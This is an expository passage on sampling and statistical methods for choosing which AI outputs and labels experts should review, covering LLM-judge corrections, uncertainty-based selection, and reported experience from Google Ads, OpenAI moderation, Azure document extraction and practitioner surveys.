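The gain in precision may disappear if we account for review time. Assuming, as before, that experts take two minutes to approve a correct answer and eight to fix a wrong one, they would need about 854 minutes to review all the flagged outputs and 180 others. If they spent that time reviewing 340 random outputs, the standard error would be 1.2 points instead of 1.3, but they would find about 29 errors instead of 49. The difference in time would be smaller if experts only had to mark answers right or wrong.

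### How large an audit needs to be

An audit sample can reveal confident errors, but measuring how common they are takes many reviews. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, about 4.5% of the answers outside the queue were wrong. Estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes about 400 reviews, twice the whole budget. With an audit of 50 answers, reviewers could not reliably distinguish a rate of 4.5% from one of 9%.

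A small audit that finds no errors is also weak evidence that the error rate is low. If experts check n random outputs and find none wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. For 50 outputs, that limit is 6%, or about 590 errors among the 9,800 unreviewed answers. Combining audits from several weeks gives a better estimate, but it is an average over that period and may hide a recent change.

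### Starting from an LLM judge's verdicts

Expert labels go further if a model has already made a rough guess about every output. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from the average of those guesses and use the expert labels to correct it:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the model's prediction of the label, yᵢ is the expert's label, and ξᵢ is 1 if an expert reviewed output i and 0 otherwise. The sum now runs over all the outputs.

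Suppose an LLM judge grades all 1,000 outputs and fails 120, which suggests an error rate of 12%. Experts review a random 200, so each reviewed output has a weight of 5. They find 12 good answers that the judge failed and 5 bad answers that it passed. The correction is (5 − 12) × 5 = −35, and the estimate is (120 − 35)/1,000 = 8.5%. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it noisier.

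*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. Measuring those rates on an uncertainty-ranked queue would give the wrong values, because the queue contains a larger share of hard cases than the full set of outputs.

The judge in this example is wrong about roughly 60 + 25 = 85 outputs. The system it grades makes the same number of errors, so a judge that passed every output would be just as accurate. The corrected estimate is slightly noisier than one that ignores the judge and counts the errors in the same 200 outputs.

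Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, deal with this by multiplying every fᵢ by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the model's predictions, and at λ = 1 it uses them in full. They choose the λ that minimises the variance. In the example, that λ is about 0.47, which makes the variance 30% lower than it would be without the judge.

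Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The judge in the example is exactly as accurate as the system. Even if it caught all 85 errors, and its only mistakes were marking 85 good answers as errors, it would reduce the variance by only about 45%. In the paper's experiments, the reduction in expert labels was smaller still. The limit matters most for the newest models, since a team may have no better model to use as a judge. It doesn't apply when a strong model grades a much weaker one.

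### Labelling where the prediction is likely to be wrong

Zrnic and Candès call their method active inference because it chooses which labels to collect. They prove that the variance is lowest when an output's chance of review is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the judge's uncertainty about the grade, not the generator's uncertainty about its answer.

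The largest reported saving in tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins was over 80% of the labels. This is relative to labeling at random without a model, so it combines the benefits of using predictions and choosing what to label.

The method's weak point is a confident mistake. If the uncertainty score is near zero and the prediction is wrong, the output has a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some uniform sampling:

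chance of review = (1 − τ) × (chance based on uncertainty) + τ × (budget/N)

The share of uniform sampling, τ, was tuned on past data where available, and set to 0.5 by default when the model was still learning from the new labels. Some later work uses 0.1. With 200 reviews for 10,000 answers, uniform sampling alone would give each answer a 2% chance of review, so τ = 0.1 guarantees each answer at least a 0.2% chance. A single confident mistake could then have a weight of up to 500 and move the estimate by five points. With τ = 0.5, the largest weight is 100, and the same mistake moves the estimate by at most one point. A small review budget therefore needs a larger share of uniform sampling than a large one.

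Gligorić and colleagues adapted active inference to language models and called the result confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o labels every text and, in response to a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is correct. As human labels come in, the researchers train a small model to predict GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence. A text's chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of the predicted squared error.

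The tests used 500 human labels on politeness in online requests, headlines about global warming, and political bias in the news. The table shows each method's gain in effective sample size over using human labels alone. A gain of 30% means that the method's estimate from 500 human labels was as precise as an estimate from 650 human labels alone.

| Quantity estimated | Confidence-driven | Random texts, GPT-4o's labels used in full |
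|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on warming | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

The last two rows are the closest to an error rate, because they estimate a simple proportion. In those rows, the confidence-driven method made each label worth only 8% and 2% more than random selection did. Even those gains don't come from selection alone, because the confidence-driven version tuned λ while the random version fixed it at 1. In the two politeness rows, the selection rule also favoured texts with more influence on the result, regardless of GPT-4o's confidence, so the 319% is poor evidence for choosing texts by uncertainty.

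The study's evidence against relying on model labels alone is much stronger. GPT-4o agreed with people more on global warming than on the other two topics, but its labels alone gave a link in the wrong direction on global warming. The 90% confidence interval from those labels never contained the value from the full set of human labels.

Tuning λ protects the estimate from bad predictions but not from badly chosen review probabilities. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate confidence scores could make the estimate worse than one from uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows this happening with a model trained on little data, whose poor uncertainty scores led to extreme review probabilities. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a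 smoother relationship between the uncertainty score and the chance of review.

### A comparison across 2,361 hypotheses

In 2025, researchers tested these methods on a much larger scale. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, and called such errors "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them.

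With no human labels in the analysis, about 31% of conclusions were wrong for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The researchers then added between 25 and 1,000 human labels. They chose the texts at random, by lowest stated confidence, or by the confidence-driven rule with 10% uniform sampling, and used the labels in three ways:

- **Replacing the model's labels on those texts, with no correction.** False positives stayed at 30% to 38%, although the tests were meant to allow 5%.
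- **Correcting the estimate statistically.** With confidence-driven inference, false positives fell to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed many more real effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with no correction.
- **Using the human labels alone.** With 1,000 labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used a language model.

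How the researchers used the labels mattered far more than how they chose the texts. Random, low-confidence and confidence-driven sampling had almost the same error rates, whether the researchers used human labels alone or mixed human and model labels without correction.

One likely reason is that the models' stated confidence was not well calibrated on these tasks, so it gave the selection rules little useful information. The researchers also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and uncertain texts may be easier to label correctly in such a dataset than in real expert review.

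These hypotheses were about differences between two groups of texts, such as manifestos from two parties. If low-confidence sampling distorts both groups in a similar way, the distortions can cancel out when the groups are compared. Estimating a single error rate involves no such comparison, so the result doesn't mean that a team can measure one from its least confident outputs.

### Choosing which test questions to label

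A team can also use selection to estimate a model's score on a test when experts have time to write answers for only some of the questions. Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on medical and science questions. They turned each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement about the model's second most likely answer, so that uncertainty scores would be comparable across questions. They then measured the squared error of the estimated score, averaged over budgets from 5% to 50% of the questions:

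| Selection rule | PubMedQA | MedQA | ARC | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Entropy | 15.26 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.99 |
| Cross-entropy with a uniform guess | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

*(All values in thousandths. Lower is better.)*

The best of the nine rules had about 40% less error than random sampling, roughly the reduction a team would get by labeling two-thirds more randomly chosen outputs. But seven of the nine did worse than random sampling overall. Plain entropy, the obvious choice for a review queue, had nearly twice the error of random sampling.

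It is also unclear whether the winning rule favours uncertain questions. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that it gives less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident. But their printed formula, −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), equals 0.69 when the model is undecided and 2.31 when it is 99% sure, so it would select confident answers more often. Entropy does the opposite, falling from 0.69 to 0.06. Under entropy, a confident mistake is unlikely to be selected but gets a large weight in the estimate if it is, which may be why entropy did so badly.

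*Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2026) compares eight selection strategies on 18 language datasets and reports up to 95% fewer labels, with estimates within 1% of the score on the full test set. The 95% comes from a run on film reviews that stopped after 50 labels out of a budget of 1,000, so it doesn't measure savings over random sampling. The strategies generally performed about as well as each other and as random sampling, though the paper's new strategy, Agreement, did slightly better at small budgets. Agreement measures variation inside a separate text-processing model, not the uncertainty of the model being tested.

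Two details of the method make the saving less certain. Purificato and colleagues prove that their weighted estimate is unbiased if the software draws items at random with known probabilities, but they describe adding the highest-scoring items, which would give the others no chance of selection at that step. They also stop labeling early when the weighted and unweighted estimates from the same labels differ by less than one point, but both estimates can be wrong together. With 50 randomly chosen items labeled and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is still about three points.

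## Reports from working systems and practitioners

A few organisations have described how they choose items for expert review in live systems. Their reports cover conditions that simulations leave out: labels come from experts judging new cases instead of from a stored dataset, violations are rare, and the policy that defines a violation can change. But few of these reports compare the chosen items with a random sample labelled by the same experts.

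### Google's ad classifier

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google Ads trains language models to recognise ads that break its policies. For a policy against clickbait, the process works like this:

1. A model that has read a description of clickbait, but has no special training, labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign.
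2. Software sorts the "clickbait" ads into clusters of similar ads, then does the same for the "benign" ads. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the software finds the ads that are closest together but have opposite labels, and sends these pairs to experts. If the budget is too small for all of them, pairs that cover more of the range of ads go first.
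4. The software splits the experts' labels at random into one set for fine-tuning the model and another for evaluating it.
5. The fine-tuned model labels the ads again. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The table shows how well each model agreed with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement):

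| Model | Task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 billion | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The larger model's agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher when it was trained on the selected labels. The smaller model only matched its crowd-trained version, but it did so with far fewer labels. Every model stopped improving while its agreement with experts was still well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

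The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the experiments, the reduction was about 220-fold on the easier task and 400-fold on the harder one. The experts did more work than those ratios suggest, because two experts rated each item and the evaluation sets also needed labels. In total, the experts made roughly 1,300 judgments for the easier task and 800 for the harder one.

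The larger model did improve, but this doesn't show that the selection rule works, because the two training sets differed in three ways. One contained confusable ads, had labels from experts, and about 40% of its ads broke the policy. The other had labels from crowdworkers, and about 5% of its ads broke the policy.

Label quality could explain much of the gain. On the selected ads, the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one, so a model that copied the crowd perfectly would score no higher. Krause and Chang say expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced ones reliably.

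The evaluation doesn't include a comparison in which experts label 400 randomly chosen ads. Selection would easily do better in that comparison, as it did with Lewis and Gale's rare headlines, because fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait and the random sample would contain about four at most. A more useful comparison would draw ads at random from the model's "clickbait" and "benign" groups, in proportions that make about 40% of them real clickbait. If the confusable pairs still trained a better model, the improvement could be attributed to the selection rule.

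Another problem is that the test items came from the same selection process as the training items. The scores therefore measure performance on confusable ads, the kind the expert-trained models were trained on, rather than on ordinary traffic. If a model catches 90% of clickbait and wrongly flags 5% of benign ads, about 8% of its flags will be wrong on a test set that is 40% clickbait. On live traffic that is 1% clickbait, about 85% of its flags will be wrong. Ordinary benign ads are probably easier to recognise, so the true figure may be lower, but measuring the difference would require a test on ordinary ads.

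*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a production system that avoids this problem. It uses a model's risk scores to help sample from logs of what users saw, but items with low scores can still be selected. It then reweights the results, as in the previous section, to represent the whole platform. A language model does most of the labelling using expert-reviewed prompts, and the team keeps checking its labels against a trusted set. This makes labelling about 15 times faster than with people alone.

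Even a fair test of Google's method would provide little evidence about token entropy or stated confidence, because the method uses only the model's labels and the distances between ads. It may therefore find some confident errors. If a model confidently gives opposite labels to two nearly identical ads, at least one label is probably wrong, and the pair can go to experts even though both uncertainty scores are low. The method would still miss an error that the model repeats across a whole group of similar ads, because none of the neighbouring ads would have the opposite label.

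### OpenAI's moderation classifier

An older report does include a random comparison. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI trained a classifier to detect sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment. Its current version scored a large random sample of production texts, and three methods then chose which ones people would label:

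- Random sampling, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic.
- Random sampling from texts that scored above a threshold for some category, which were likely violations.
- Uncertainty sampling, which took the texts with scores closest to 0.5.

The team changed the mix over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

To test the mix, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier with it and another with random sampling alone. Both started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the software scored 500,000 production texts and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen by the mix were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The classifier trained on the mix improved more in every category.

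Hateful content that calls for violence, the rarest category, made up 0.03% of the random texts and 0.67% of those chosen by the mix. At those rates, labeling 6,000 texts would yield about two examples with random selection and about 40 with the mix. The second set would very likely train a better classifier.

This is good evidence that random sampling wastes labels when violations are rare. It is much weaker evidence for uncertainty sampling, because the experiment never used uncertainty sampling alone. The high-scoring texts may have supplied most of the violations, and the classifier was often fairly sure about those. Markov and colleagues call their strategy "quite simple" and leave a comparison of its alternatives to future work.

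The results for the rarest categories may also be noisy. The classifiers were tested on about 5,500 production texts. If those were a random sample, they would include only one or two calls for violence.

OpenAI also reports that it held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous texts and those on which its annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then used the discussions to clarify the labelling instructions. Simulations miss this use of difficult cases, which can make all later labels more consistent.

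Random checks worked badly for auditing the annotators. Nearly all texts are harmless, so an annotator who missed most violations could still agree with the auditor almost every time. OpenAI instead checked twenty texts per category: ten that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier gave a probability above 50% of being undesired. The second group can reveal violations that the annotators missed, but not ones that the classifier also missed.

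### A CV sorter that dropped uncertainty sampling

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool whose developers removed uncertainty sampling. The tool runs on a Dutch platform for academic jobs and suggests an order in which a hiring committee should read applicants' CVs. The committee labels some CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and a small model retrains after each label. At first, a "suggest next" button opened the CV the model was least certain about.

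Mohammadi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 300 artificial CVs, half of them relevant. They counted how many CVs a committee would have to read to find 95% of the relevant ones, including the CVs it read in order to label them:

| Method | Relevant CVs among 120 labelled | CVs read in total |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | n/a | 196 |
| Random | 60 | 207 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 22 | 245 |

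The committee needs to find 143 relevant CVs. With uncertainty sampling, it reads 120 CVs and finds only 22 relevant ones, so it has to read at least 121 more even if the model then ranks the rest perfectly. The total is then at least 241, close to the measured 245. The extra reading therefore comes almost entirely from which CVs the committee read first, not from a worse ranking of the others.

A small number of labels still helped with other methods. With random labelling, the total stayed below the no-label figure until after 80 labels, while with uncertainty sampling it exceeded that figure from about two dozen labels on. Uncertainty sampling's one advantage was that it never left out a relevant CV, whereas random labelling missed 3% to 4% of those in the test set.

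The new button suggests CVs from across the range of scores, drawing from the middle bands twice as often as from the extremes. The developers advise committees to stop after labelling a couple of dozen CVs.

The study matters for expert review because it counts reading that label-based comparisons leave out, but its result may not carry over to finding errors. In the study, 82% of the CVs that uncertainty sampling chose were irrelevant. In a review queue, uncertain outputs usually contain more errors than average, so reading them helps find those errors. The study also used artificial CVs and no human readers, and it measured the number of CVs rather than reading time.

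### Confidence scores for individual fields

Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding extracts information from documents such as invoices and insurance forms. For each extracted value, it returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and the value's location on the page. *Azure Content Understanding* (Baeke, 2026) describes an independent developer's trial in which the service read an invoice number with a confidence of 0.989 and returned the corners of a box around it.

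Filcik (2026) explains in *From extraction to action* that the score comes from a separate model, which Microsoft trained to estimate whether each value is correct, rather than from asking the language model how confident it is.

A team can set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of field. In its documentation, Microsoft gives the example of sending an invoice to manual review if the confidence in its total is below 0.80. The threshold could be higher for the date a contract ends and lower for a comments field, where a mistake matters less.

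Reviewing fields instead of whole documents can save a lot of reading. Suppose an invoice has 20 fields, and each has an independent 2% chance of falling below its threshold. About a third of invoices would have at least one flagged field, but experts who checked only the flagged fields would check 2% of the values. Showing where each value appears on the page also helps, because the expert doesn't have to search for it. This could reduce the extra time that uncertain items usually take. It works best for values that appear word for word in the document, since a summary or a piece of advice has no single place on the page to check.

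Filcik reports that a large insurer used these scores and locations to choose which values people should review, and that its review burden fell by nearly 50% compared with its previous systems. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it does not name the insurer. The new system may also have extracted values more accurately or sorted pages better, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the choice of what to review. A lower review burden is also an improvement only if few errors remain among the values that nobody checks.

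Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) reports that a new confidence scoring method improved AUROC by about 9% with GPT-4.1 and 14% with GPT-5.2 in internal tests, but that the scores were significantly worse with the small models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Microsoft advises customers to avoid those two models when confidence scores matter, and to recalibrate their thresholds whenever they change models. A cheaper model could therefore cost more overall if its worse scores lead experts to review more values that are already correct.

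### What practitioners report

Company reports mostly come from teams whose systems worked well enough to publish. The survey by Romberg and colleagues also includes people who decided against active learning. Of its 144 respondents, 63 (44%) had used active learning. In a 2009 survey by Tomanek and Olsson, 20% had used it to support annotation.

The increase is probably smaller than it looks. The 44% includes people who had only run simulations, and Romberg and colleagues personally invited 601 co-authors of papers on active learning. Most respondents worked in universities, and Europe was over-represented. The two surveys also recruited different samples, so Romberg and colleagues compare the surveys' main findings without testing for a trend.

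The same three obstacles appear in both surveys.

**Setup is complicated.** Among respondents who had not chosen active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected implementing it to be too much work. A team has to choose a model, a selection rule and a stopping point, and new research keeps adding options.

**Savings are hard to predict.** They depend on the data, the model and the selection rule, so a team may do the setup work and end up no better off than with random sampling. Respondents considered 91% of their 33 recent projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67%. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements, because a team that labels only selected items can't tell how well random ones would have worked. Still, 28 of the 33 people who had tried the method would use it again.

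People who were disappointed with active learning most often blamed a lack of suitable tools. Four of the people who gave this explanation had used an annotation tool that supported active learning. Just over half of the projects used such a tool, and four of those tools were built in-house.

Users worry less than they did in 2009 about annotators waiting for the model to choose the next items. In the new survey, more than half would accept a one-day wait between rounds. This makes slower selection methods practical, as long as the experts have other work in the meantime.

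Among people who had used active learning, the most commonly reported obstacle was difficult annotation cases, followed by the involvement of several annotators. Uncertainty sampling is likely to make both problems worse. But 24% of users had chosen active learning partly to find difficult examples for their annotation guidelines.
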